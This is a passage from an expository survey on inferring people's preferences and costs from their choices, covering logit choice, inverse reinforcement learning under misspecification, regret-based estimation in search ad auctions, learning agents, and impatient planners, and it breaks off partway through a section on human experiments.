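Suppose a doctor treats half of the patients whose risk of a heart attack is 0.3 and 73% of those whose risk is 0.4. No cutoff on risk fits this record, because she treats only some of the patients at each risk level. Like the bail judges, she might have evidence that isn't in the record. It is more common to assume that she has a single $c$ and chooses with random error, making serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

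### Logit choice

Under *logit choice*, a person picks option $a$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta V(b)}},$$

where $V(a)$ is the value of the option to them and $\beta$ is their *precision*. With $\beta = 0$ they choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. Computer scientists call this Boltzmann rationality.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden derived this formula from different assumptions. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), Luce assumed that the ratio between the probabilities of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. Each probability must then be proportional to some positive weight, and $e^{\beta V}$ is one such weight. In McFadden's 1974 model, people always choose the best option, but part of each option's value is hidden from the observer and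 varies at random. The formula follows if the hidden parts are independent and share the bell-like Gumbel distribution. So logit choice can describe someone who makes mistakes, or someone who makes none but cares about things the observer can't see.

Luce's assumption fails when two options are near copies of each other. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, discuss McFadden's example of a commuter who can drive or take a red bus. Say she does each half the time. If the bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, she will still drive half the time and split the rest between the buses. An observer who assumes logit choice sees her drive twice as often as she takes either bus, and wrongly infers that she prefers driving. This can't happen with only two options, but Laidlaw and Russell rely on the same assumption when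 they say their results extend to decisions with more than two.

For the doctor, the value of an option is minus its expected loss. As for a perfect doctor, treating is better than not treating by $q - c$, and

$$P(\text{treat}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(q-c)}}.$$

She treats half of the patients at $q = c$, so her $c$ is 0.3. The logarithm of the odds of treatment equals $\beta(q-c)$. At $q = 0.4$ it is $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$ and $q - c$ is 0.1, so $\beta$ is 10. The slope of the curve at $q = c$ is $\beta/4$, so near 0.3 each extra percentage point of risk raises her treatment rate by 2.5 points.

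### What random error reveals

Random error makes $c$ harder to estimate from borderline patients. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the standard error after $m$ decisions is roughly $1/\sqrt{\beta m}$. Estimating this doctor's $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes somewhat over 150 decisions, compared with 74 for a perfect doctor. Halving the tolerated error quadruples the number of decisions needed, but only doubles it for a perfect doctor.

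Random error shows how strongly someone prefers one option to another. A person who always picks A from A, B and C reveals only that A is the best. If they instead pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and their choices follow the logit model, the logarithms of the ratios show that B beats C by about 1.6 times as much as A beats B. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves a general version of this for decisions in sequence. Logit choices determine the person's whole ranking of courses of action, including the order of the inferior ones, which perfect choices leave open.

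An observer can infer this doctor's $c$ even from clear cases, which would give no information about a perfect doctor's $c$. With $c = 0.3$ and $\beta = 10$, she treats 4.7% of patients who are certainly healthy and fails to treat about 1 in 1,100 of those certainly having a heart attack. The log odds of treatment are −3 and 7, respectively. Their difference is $\beta$, so $\beta = 10$ and $c = 3/10$. The observer would need thousands of clear cases to measure such rare slips, and the calculation works only if the rate of slips depends on their harm exactly as the formula requires.

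### What stays open

In general, the observer can identify only $\beta$ multiplied by the differences in value, because doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities the same. In the treatment decision, the two costs add up to one by definition, which fixes the scale and gives $\beta$ a definite number. The observer still can't tell from that number whether the doctor cares a lot about her patients and is careless, or cares less and is careful. The calculation also assumes that $\beta$ stays the same throughout the record, which is unlikely for someone who is still learning.

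A constant error in judging risk is as hard to detect here as it was for a doctor who chooses without random error. If the doctor judges every risk to be 0.1 too low, her treatment rate depends on $q - 0.1 - c$, the same as if she judged risk correctly and her $c$ were 0.1 higher.

More remains open when each choice affects the next. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use a relative of logit choice in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. They restate a known result that lists every reward function consistent with the observed choices. With the scale fixed so that $\beta = 1$, and $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ as the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ at time $t$, these are

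$$r_t(s,a) = \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + \nu_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nu_{t+1}(s')\big].$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor (the weight on a reward one step later), $s'$ is the next situation, and $\nu$ can be any set of numbers, one for each situation and time, with zeros once the task is over. Someone who walks from one place to another may like the second place or dislike the first, and different values of $\nu$ produce both explanations. If the reward doesn't change over time, as Skalse and Abate assume, the remaining explanations rank courses of action identically, so the observer can safely use any of them in the same environment. The rankings may differ once actions have different consequences.

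### A cost parameter that varies from case to case

The doctor's record also fits someone who never makes a mistake but whose $c$ changes from patient to patient. Let $T$ be her threshold for a given patient, drawn at random. She treats when $q$ is at least $T$, so her treatment rate at each level of risk is the share of thresholds at or below it:

$$P(\text{treat} \mid q) = P(T \le q).$$

The treatment rates therefore show the distribution of $c$. For this doctor, 27% of thresholds are at or below 0.2, half are at or below 0.3, and 73% are at or below 0.4.

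Robertson and colleagues prove that every expert whose rate of "yes" rises with $q$ matches exactly one distribution of thresholds. A rate that rises from 0 to 1 is a distribution function, so the observer can treat it as the distribution of the expert's threshold. For example, an expert who makes mistakes in a fixed share of cases behaves as if the threshold were usually $c$ but sometimes 0 or 1. A panel of experts with different thresholds behaves like one expert whose threshold varies in the same way.

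The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the doctor's performance. If she has a single $c$ of 0.3 and risks are spread evenly, her random errors add about 0.014 to her average loss, and she would do better with a fixed cutoff at 0.3. If her $c$ really varies, using that cutoff would reverse decisions that were right by her own standards. We can't tell from the treatment rates which explanation is true. Asking her to decide the same case twice might help, if she can't remember her first answer, because a different decision the second time would be hard to explain by anything about the patient.

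Robertson and colleagues also expect this description to fit experts with missing or additional information, as long as their decisions are nearly optimal given what they know. It doesn't fit the doctor who looks only at pain, because her treatment rate falls as risk rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

### Questioning an expert who makes random errors

Robertson and colleagues prove that if the expert is perfect and all thresholds are equally likely beforehand, no way of choosing questions does better on average than halving the range of possible thresholds each time. If the expert sometimes makes mistakes, ruling out half of the range after one answer could discard the true threshold. Their method, *probabilistic bisection*, instead shifts probability from one half to the other.

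Suppose the observer knows that the expert answers correctly 75% of the time. If the expert says "treat" for a first case with a risk of 0.5, the probability that the threshold is below 0.5 rises from 50% to 75%. The observer next asks about a case with a risk of 1/3, because the threshold is now equally likely to be above or below that value. If the expert's chance of answering correctly is the same for every case and above one half, the error in the estimated threshold shrinks exponentially with the number of questions.

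The exponential gain depends on that chance being constant. A doctor who follows logit choice answers almost at random near her threshold, where the most useful questions are. With $\beta = 10$, it would take about 43 patients at a risk of 0.35 for her majority decision to correctly place her threshold below that risk 95% of the time. At a risk of 0.31, it would take about 1,080. Robertson and colleagues handle this by repeating each question on similar cases until one answer has a clear majority. They prove that the estimate still converges, but the guaranteed error shrinks more slowly than one over the square root of the number of answers.

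Voting removes only random error. The method finds the point where the expert says "yes" half the time, or some other chosen share of the time, and the observer has to assume that this point reflects what the expert really wants. For a panel, this point is the median member's threshold. For a doctor who reads every risk 0.1 too low, it is 0.1 above her true threshold $c$, no matter which questions the observer asks.

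Robertson and colleagues tested the method on a dataset of 569 breast cancer cases, with simulated experts who used 15, 25 or all 30 of the recorded features. After 30 answers, the average error in the threshold was between 0.05 and 0.06, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for an observer who couldn't choose the cases. They did not test it on people, and they acknowledge that real human error may complicate the results.

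### How people infer each other's preferences

People may expect others to follow logit choice, whether or not they actually do. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2011) gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between bags of candy. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular candy, X. Choosing X alone over a bag of four other candies is strong evidence, whereas choosing a bag of four that includes X over a single other candy is weak evidence, since most people would do that anyway.

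The logit model assumed that almost all candies have positive value and that a bag's value is the sum of its candies' values. It used Bayes' rule to work out what each choice implied about X. Jern and colleagues ranked the cards either by the average inferred value of X or by the probability that X was the person's favourite. They compared these rankings with two simpler ones, one based only on how likely the choice would be if X were the favourite and the other based only on how surprising the choice was. Another 42 students did the same task with electric shocks instead of candies, judging how well the person tolerated shock X. The table shows the 2017 paper's rank correlations with the students' average rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement.

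| Cards ranked by | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Average inferred value of X | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| How surprising the choice was | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| How likely the choice was if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |

The last ranking did so badly because it doesn't account for other reasons for a choice. Someone offered only one bag is certain to take it whether or not X is their favourite.

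Another kind of model uses no theory of choice and just adds up visible features of each card, such as the number of candies the person turned down. With ten features, this model had a correlation of 0.77 with the students' rankings of candy cards it hadn't been fitted to, compared with 0.98 for the logit model on the same cards. A version that penalised complexity reached 0.85. For shocks, the logit model's advantage nearly disappeared, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.88 for the penalised version. A single feature also fitted 21 of 39 students better than the logit model did, although the best feature varied between students.

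The experiment doesn't favour the logit formula in particular. A rule based on normally distributed errors gave a correlation of 0.97 for candies, and one that makes choice probabilities proportional to value gave 0.96. A later experiment by Jern and colleagues provides better evidence that people expect others to choose with some randomness. In it, 30 people compared pairs of records, some of which differed only in how often someone had made the same choice. A perfect chooser's second identical choice adds no information, but the participants took repeated choices as stronger evidence of a preference, as the logit model predicts.

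These results show that the logit model describes an ordinary way people interpret each other's choices, though that interpretation could still be wrong about the person choosing.

### When mistakes are not random

The main objection to logit choice is that people's mistakes follow patterns. Laidlaw and Russell, for example, describe people as systematically suboptimal. Skalse and Abate asked what an observer with unlimited data would infer by assuming logit choice when the decision maker follows some other rule. The observer still finds the best actions if the decision maker takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. But to recover the full ranking of courses of action, the observer can be wrong only about $\beta$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports much the same for the model with a bonus for unpredictability,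 where the observer can be wrong only about the bonus's weight if the ranking is to be right.

The logit model can infer an objective far from the true one when the chance of an error doesn't depend on how serious the error is. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.1$ slips at random on 5% of all patients, and works where every patient is clearly healthy or clearly sick. She treats 5% of the healthy patients and 95% of the sick ones. The logit model fits both rates exactly with $c = 0.5$ and $\beta = 5.9$, because it takes equal error rates to mean equally serious errors. The inferred objective gives the right decision in every clear case. But if she moves to a hospital with borderline patients, the model predicts that she will treat 15% of those with a risk of 0.2, when she will actually treat 95%.

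Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the inferred reward ranks all courses of action correctly. They prove that for logit choice, and any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward, the error can be arbitrarily near 1, however closely the behaviour matches the model's predictions. For example, if someone picks A over B 51% of the time, a drop of two percentage points reverses the inferred ranking. Because the measure ignores the size of the reward, this reversal gives the largest possible error even though the person hardly cares which option they get.

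A slightly wrong discount factor can also cause an error of at least 0.5, because the terms in $\nu$ no longer cancel. Suppose the observer assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ and infers a reward in which $\nu$ is 100 for one place and zero elsewhere. Arriving there then gives a reward of −90, and being there a step later gives 100, which is worth 90 at the time of arrival. If the true factor is 0.95, the later reward is worth 95 at that time, so each visit seems to bring a gain of 5 that the person never valued. This gain can be arbitrarily large, since $\nu$ can be any number.

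These are worst cases over all possible reward functions, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible functions may avoid some of them. The treatment decision is restricted in this way, since only $c$ and $\beta$ are unknown. For the doctor with $\beta = 10$, an error of two percentage points in her treatment rate near $q = c$ moves the estimate of $c$ by only about 0.008. For a doctor with $\beta = 0.5$, who decides almost at random, the same error moves it by 0.16.

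One defence of logit choice is that it predicts behaviour well, which may be enough for someone who only wants to imitate an expert. Skalse and Abate accept that the true objective matters less for imitation, but they cite evidence that data simulated with the standard models differ detectably from human data. They mention that researchers can improve the models by adding known biases by hand, as Chan, Critch and Dragan have done, or by trying to learn the model of behaviour from data. The second approach runs into Armstrong and Mindermann's problem unless the observer makes further assumptions.

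Even perfect prediction wouldn't show that the inferred objective is right. Suppose a doctor with $c = 0.3$ reads every risk 0.1 too low and otherwise follows logit choice. The model fits her record exactly with $c = 0.4$, and will predict her decisions in any hospital where she misreads risks by the same amount. If the hospital gives her a calculator that displays the true risk, she will start treating most patients between 0.3 and 0.4, which the model didn't predict. If the hospital instead programs a machine with the inferred $c$ to decide for her, the machine will leave those patients untreated, against her wishes.

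## Advertisers who are still learning how to bid

Someone who is still learning makes different mistakes at the start than later, so neither a fixed rule nor a fixed precision fits their whole record. Advertisers on search engines learn as they bid. Each time a person searches, the search engine runs an auction for the advertising spaces on the results page. An advertiser may take part in thousands of these auctions without knowing what the others will bid. The observer sees the bids and wants to know what a click is worth to the advertiser.

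Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study ad auctions on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing multiplies each bid by a score for the ad and gives the best positions to the ads with the highest results. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks, and the price is the lowest bid that would have kept the ad's position. A higher bid therefore brings more clicks, but they cost more. If a click is worth $v$ to the advertiser, their gain over a week is $v$ times the number of clicks, minus the total cost.

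### Regret instead of equilibrium

Economists usually infer $v$ by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which each advertiser's bid is the best reply to everyone else's. The observer then finds the value that would make the observed bid the best reply, much as with a perfect doctor. Nekipelov and colleagues doubt that search auctions reach an equilibrium. Advertisers would need a lot of information about each other, and best replies can be hard to compute. New campaigns start every day and the search engine keeps running experiments, so last week's best bid may not be the best now. There may also be several equilibria, which complicates inferring values from bids.

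They assume only that the advertiser has little *regret*, which is how much better the best fixed bid would have done, in hindsight, than the bids actually made. Suppose an advertiser got $K$ clicks at a total cost of $C$, and that always bidding $b$ would have brought $K(b)$ clicks at a cost of $C(b)$. The regret is

$$\max_b\,\big[v\,K(b) - C(b)\big] - \big[v\,K - C\big].$$

Many learning methods guarantee that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, and some use only the results of the advertiser's own bids. The observer doesn't need to know which method the advertiser uses. For an advertiser who never changes their bid, zero regret means that the bid was a best reply. Assuming low regret is weaker than assuming equilibrium because it also allows bids that keep changing.

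### What each alternative bid shows

Suppose an advertiser pays 12 for 10 clicks, and each click is worth $v$ to it. A higher bid would have brought 14 clicks for 20, and a lower one 6 clicks for 6. If the advertiser has no regret about the higher bid, then $14v - 20$ is at most $10v - 12$, so $v$ is at most 2, which is what each of the four extra clicks would have cost. The lower bid would have saved 6 and lost four clicks, so if the advertiser has no regret about that bid either, $v$ is at least 1.5.

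If the observer allows a regret of up to $\varepsilon$, each alternative may beat the actual bids by up to that much, and both bounds loosen. The advertiser could also have stayed out of the auctions.

| Alternative | Clicks | Cost | Bound on the value of a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bid | 14 | 20 | at most $2 + \varepsilon/4$ |
| Lower bid | 6 | 6 | at least $1.5 - \varepsilon/4$ |
| No bid | 0 | 0 | at least $1.2 - \varepsilon/10$ |

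Staying out adds nothing when regret is small, but it gives the tighter lower bound once $\varepsilon$ is above 2. In general, write $\Delta K(b)$ and $\Delta C(b)$ for the extra clicks and extra cost of always bidding $b$. The pair $(v, \varepsilon)$ fits the record if, for every alternative $b$,

$$v\,\Delta K(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon.$$

Each alternative corresponds to a straight line on a graph of $v$ against $\varepsilon$ and rules out every pair $(v, \varepsilon)$ on one side of that line. The remaining pairs form a convex region, which Nekipelov and colleagues call the *rationalizable set*. Adding alternatives can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

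Some bidding records imply positive regret whatever the value $v$ of a click. Suppose a second advertiser faces the same auctions but experiments, bidding low half of the time and high the other half, and pays 13 for 10 clicks. The first advertiser's steady bid would have brought 10 clicks for 12, so the second advertiser's regret is at least 1 for every $v$. If that regret is exactly 1, $v$ again lies between 1.5 and 2.

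To draw these lines, the observer must know what results other bids would have produced. The search engine's records contain the competitors' bids, the scores and the chance of a click in each position, so the observer can rerun each past auction with a different bid. This calculation keeps the competitors' bids fixed, although competitors might have reacted to the different bid.

There are often too many auctions to rerun them all. Nekipelov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the error in the region estimated from a sample of $N$ auctions shrinks at least as fast as $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$. At this rate, halving the error takes a little over eight times as many auctions. This is almost as fast as the $N^{-1/3}$ rate that earlier work achieved by assuming equilibrium. As with the bail judges, more data don't narrow the interval for $v$.

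### Nine accounts on Bing

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertisers in the same industry. They chose advertisers who changed their bids often, up to several times an hour, and so probably used software. Each advertiser's account had many ads with separate bids, called listings. For each listing, the alternative bids were all whole-cent amounts up to a maximum.

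To get a single estimate for each listing, they chose the value with the smallest *relative* regret, meaning the percentage by which the advertiser's gain fell short of the best fixed bid's. For the experimenting advertiser, a value of 1.5 gives a gain of 2 where 3 was possible, a shortfall of a third. A value of 2 gives a gain of 7 where 8 was possible, a shortfall of an eighth. The rule therefore picks 2, although every value from 1.5 to 2 gives the same absolute regret. Whenever regret is positive, the rule favours higher values in this way, because the same regret is a smaller percentage of a larger gain.

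In each account, about 30% of the listings had a relative regret of practically zero or less. Relative regret can be negative because an advertiser who changes bids at the right moments may do better than any fixed bid. The other listings were spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret the first group as having settled and the second as still learning, though they describe the first group as half of the listings. But an advertiser with a relative regret of 40% may instead be learning badly, or not at all.

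Advertisers bid on average about 60% of the estimated value of a click. They bid a slightly smaller share on listings with more regret, which Nekipelov and colleagues take as a sign that advertisers are experimenting with low bids. Their rule for choosing a value may explain part of this difference. The rule favours higher values as relative regret increases, and a higher estimated value makes the same bid a smaller share of it.

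Nobody knows what a click was worth to these advertisers, so the data can't show whether the estimates are right. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) tested the method in a controlled auction experiment with human players. The method was at least as accurate as those that assume equilibrium. Players with a high value per click minimised their regret, but those with a low value bid far too much. Overbidding makes the method overestimate the value of a click. If a click is worth only 1.2 to the advertiser who pays 12 for 10 clicks, they gain nothing and have a regret of 1.2, but an observer who assumes zero regret will put $v$ between 1.5 and 2.

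*A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017) averages over all possible values instead of picking the one with the lowest regret. It weights each value in proportion to $e^{-\lambda \times \text{regret}}$, so values that imply more regret count for less. For the steady advertiser, this gives an estimate of about 1.75 if $\lambda$ is fairly large. In the paper's data from two kinds of repeated game, the average did consistently better than the lowest-regret value, which in turn did somewhat better than the classic methods. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis propose using the regret assumption to predict future bids, which would help a search engine foresee how advertisers will react to new auction rules.

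### Learners in general

An observer can infer much less from low regret outside auctions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a viewer who is still finding out which films they like. In the simplest version, called stateless, each kind of film has a fixed reward between 0 and 1, and no choice changes the later options. The viewer learns the reward of each film they watch. The observer sees only the choices and guesses the rewards before each choice. The viewer's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, where $f(T)/T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

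The observer can find the viewer's favourite by a very simple method, which is to guess a reward of 1 for whatever the viewer chose last and 0 for everything else. Acting on that guess means repeating the viewer's previous choice, so each guess loses exactly what the viewer lost one step earlier. The first guess is arbitrary and loses at most 1. The total loss is therefore at most

$$1 + f(T).$$

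An observer who wants a single final answer can take the option that these guesses favoured most often. With three kinds of film, 10,000 choices and a total regret of at most 100, that option is at most $3\times 101/10{,}000 \approx 0.03$ worse than the best.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state a similar bound for tasks in which actions change the situation, replacing the 1 with the number of situations. They only sketch the proof, and the bound seems to fail for situations that the learner never reaches. For example, if a task starts at random in one of two rooms, and the learner starts in the first and stays there, the record can't show what to do in the second.

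No method can recover the other rewards from every learner with vanishing regret. Suppose the viewer watches only thrillers from the first evening on. Thrillers may be worth 1 and comedies and westerns nothing, or all three may be worth 1/3. The viewer has no regret in either case and leaves the same record. The value of thrillers differs by 2/3 between the two cases, so any guess at it is wrong by at least 1/3 in one of them, no matter how many evenings are observed. The observer also can't tell whether the viewer prefers comedies to westerns.

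### Why known prices make the difference

An advertiser who always makes the same bid repeats one choice, as this viewer does, but the observer can still put the value of a click between 1.5 and 2 because most of the reward in the auction is already known. Each bid is worth $v$ times a known number of clicks minus a known cost, so $v$ is the only unknown. The advertiser turns down four extra clicks at 2 each, which implies that $v$ is at most 2, and the same $v$ applies to every other bid.

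The viewer's films have no such link, because the reward of each kind of film is a separate unknown. If the viewer doesn't watch comedies, we learn only that they are no better than thrillers. In the auction, no value of $v$ makes all the bids equally good, because the low and middle bids are equally good only if $v$ is 1.5, and the middle and high ones only if $v$ is 2.

An observer can sometimes introduce prices by offering payments. *Learning to Incentivize Perfect-Knowledge Agents with Unobserved Rewards* (2023) studies an observer who offers someone payments for different options and sees only which option they pick. If a viewer switches from thrillers to comedies once the payment for comedies reaches 0.2, thrillers were worth about 0.2 more to them. In that study, the person choosing already knows their own rewards, so an observer of someone still learning would also have to allow for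 mistaken choices.

### Learners who never stop making errors

Abdel Sadek and colleagues get a better result for a learner who follows logit choice with a known precision $\beta$. The learner acts on estimates that approach the true rewards. The total error in the estimates after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, which must grow more slowly than $T$.

The observer counts how often the learner has chosen each option and inverts the logit formula. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and a viewer who has finished learning picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\log(0.73/0.27)/5 \approx 0.20$. If the viewer chose both genres equally often during the first 100 evenings, the overall share of thrillers after 1,000 evenings is 70.7%, and the observer infers a difference of 0.176. After 10,000 evenings, the inferred difference is 0.197. If $f(T)$ is proportional to $\sqrt T$,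 the observer's total error grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average error shrinks to zero.

The guarantee applies only once the learner has tried every option, and it is weak if the learner very rarely picks some option. For example, with $\beta = 10$, a learner picks an option that is worse by 1 about once for every 22,000 times they pick the better one.

The method works because the viewer with $\beta = 5$ never stops making errors. They watch comedies on 27% of evenings, and each of those evenings adds 0.2 to their regret, so their total regret grows in proportion to $T$. A learner whose average regret goes to zero eventually stops providing evidence through errors.

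Two conjectures remain open. The first is that some method can predict a logit learner's eventual choice probabilities with a total error of at most a constant times $\beta\sqrt{nT}$, where $n$ is the number of options. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second conjecture extends the first to tasks in which actions change the situation. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a method with small error in this sense would also find the best action.

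Weaker versions for the stateless case follow from results already proved. If every guessed reward is within $e$ of the truth, the divergence is at most $2\beta e$, and acting on the guesses loses at most $2e$. It is still unknown whether a method can do well before the learner has tried every option, and without depending on how rare the rarest option is. The first conjecture also needs a limit on how slowly the learner learns. If the learner's estimates stay wrong for a long time, the observer's will too, because the observer sees only the learner's choices.

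### What exploration reveals

An observer who knows *how* someone learns can infer more from their choices. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner who chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards and gets a noisy reward each time. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards. The worse an option is compared with the best, the sooner a sensible learner gives up on it, so the observer can tell how much worse it is from when the learner gives up.

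One such learner tries all options in turn and keeps an average for each. After $n$ tries of each option, it allows each average a margin of error of

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n}},$$

and drops any option whose average is at least $2C$ below the best one. At the moment it drops an option, the difference must be close to $2C$. With $T = 10{,}000$, an option that the learner drops after 200 tries is worse by about 0.61, and one that it drops after 1,000 tries by about 0.27. Guo and colleagues also give a method for learners who always choose the option with the highest average plus margin. If the observer doesn't know the constant in the margin, both methods still reveal the ratios between the differences, for instance that one option falls short by twice as much as another.

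The observer can't know more about an option than the learner found out. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any method the observer uses, there is some set of rewards for which the expected error is at least $1/(16\sqrt n)$ for an option that the learner tries $n$ times on average. Their own methods match this bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. Good learners soon stop trying bad options, so $n$ grows only like $\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Halving the error for a bad option takes about four times as many tries, which means going from 10,000 rounds to $10^{16}$. Learners who explore more reveal their rewards faster but have more regret.

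For an observer to recover the rewards, the learner's exploration must also depend on them. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who chooses at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then stays with the option that did best. The learner's average regret vanishes, but an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the random choices, and learns only which option seemed best from the final choice.

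Guo and colleagues tested their methods on simulated searches for the best way to charge a battery, using lifetimes from a mix of real and simulated data. With 20 ways of charging, the estimated lifetimes became more accurate as the search went on. An engineer could use such estimates to compare all the options in an old experiment without running it again. The learner here is a known piece of software, so the observer can reasonably claim to know how it learns.

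Other work makes similar assumptions for longer tasks. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a sequence of the learner's policies and looks for the reward that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) assumes the learner improves by small steps of known size, each in the direction that seems to raise its reward fastest.

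*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) relaxes the requirement to know the learner's exact method, but infers only what the learner currently *believes* about the options. The learners it considers choose at random, picking an option more often the better it seems and the more uncertain they are about it. The observer can calculate this uncertainty from how often the learner has tried each option, given the learner's initial uncertainty and the amount of noise in the rewards. The observer can then use the choice probabilities to infer how much better the learner believes one option is than another.

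Suppose one such learner's uncertainty is 0.25 for the favourite and 0.5 for the only alternative. If it picks the favourite 80% of the time, the difference it believes exists between them is $0.84\times(0.25+0.5) \approx 0.63$, where 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. Misjudging that 80% by 0.9 percentage points changes the estimated difference by about 0.02, but if the learner picks the favourite 99% of the time, the same error can change the estimate by 0.57. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

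The observer also has to estimate these probabilities from only one choice per round. In one simulation, the learner updates its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices, so the observer can count choices made with the same beliefs. A person who learns from every choice doesn't provide such batches. If an option happens to do badly in its first few tries, the learner may underrate it and stop choosing it, and the observer will infer the same low estimate.

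## Planners with short sight or weak self-control

Someone who has learned what each option is worth can still plan badly. They may abandon a plan when a temptation is near, or not look far enough ahead to see where the plan leads. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a walker who heads for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. The observer wants to know whether she values the café or the doughnut shop more.

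### A reversal at the shop door

Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, yet take the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. *Hyperbolic discounting* describes such changes of mind by dividing the value $u$ of a reward by a number that grows with the delay $d$:

$$\frac{u}{1+kd},$$

where $k$ measures impatience.

Suppose $k = 1$, delays are in minutes, and the walker values a doughnut at 4 and a meal at the café at 7. When she sets out, the shop is two minutes away and the café is four. The doughnut is then worth $4/3 \approx 1.33$ to her and the meal $7/5 = 1.4$, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 4 and the meal, still two minutes away, is worth $7/3 \approx 2.33$, so she goes into the shop.

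Evans and colleagues call this walker *naive* because she plans as if she will weigh the two options at the door the same way she does at the start. A *sophisticated* walker foresees that she will weigh them differently. Suppose a detour avoids the shop and reaches the café in five minutes. If the meal is worth 9 to her, the detour is worth $9/6 = 1.5$ at the start, and she takes it because she knows she would give in on the direct route. If the meal is worth 7, the detour is worth only 1.17, so she sets out for a doughnut instead. Both walkers therefore eat a doughnut when it is worth 4 and the meal is worth 7, although both value the meal more.

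### What the walk reveals

An observer who assumes that the naive walker plans consistently will conclude that she wanted a doughnut all along. If there is only one doughnut shop, nothing in her walk contradicts this.

The map that Evans and colleagues use has a second branch of the shop slightly closer to the start, say 1.9 minutes away in another direction. A consistent planner who wanted a doughnut would have gone there, and one who wanted the café would have walked past the shop on the route. Discounting at a constant rate can't explain the walk either, because each minute of waiting then reduces a reward by the same proportion, and the planner ranks the shop on the route and the café the same way at the start and at the shop door. An observer who assumes consistent planning therefore has to attribute the walk to random error.

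An observer who knows that the walker is naive and that $k = 1$ can explain every step. Let $D$ be the value of the doughnut and $V$ the value of the meal. She passed up the nearer branch, so $V/5$ is more than $D/2.9$. She went in at the door, so $D$ is more than $V/3$. Together these give

$$1.72\,D < V < 3\,D.$$

If she had no impatience and walked straight to the café, the observer would learn only that $V$ is larger than $D$. Because her self-control is weak, the observer also learns something about how *much* more she values the café. In a similar example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational planner moves away from a hole whatever the rewards are, but an optimistic one takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

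These bounds depend on $k$. With $k = 3$, $V$ lies between 1.94 and 7 times $D$. If $k$ could be anything, $V$ could be any multiple of $D$ above about 1.05, so the observer would still know that she values the café more, but would know little about how much more.

In the approach of Evans and colleagues, the observer need not know $k$ or the walker's type. The observer considers many possible walkers, who differ in their values, beliefs, impatience and amount of random error, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each one given the route. If the walker who goes into the shop is known to know the map, the observer concludes that she is either naive or very erratic. If she may not know the map, she may have been unaware that the nearer branch was open.

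Observing more walks can help to infer the walker's preference. In another example, she chooses doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the long route to the café. A model that doesn't allow for changes of mind infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as an error. The joint method gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café.

The method treats the walker's undiscounted values as her real preferences. That seems right for another of the paper's examples, someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. But the walker does prefer the doughnut when she is at the shop door, and no record of her walks can show that the plan she made at a distance reflects her aims better than the choice she made up close. Treating the undiscounted values as her real preferences is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

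### How people explain the same walks

Evans and colleagues compared their method with human judgements in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, then either the walk into the doughnut shop or the detour. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the walk into the shop, and avoiding temptation highest for the detour.

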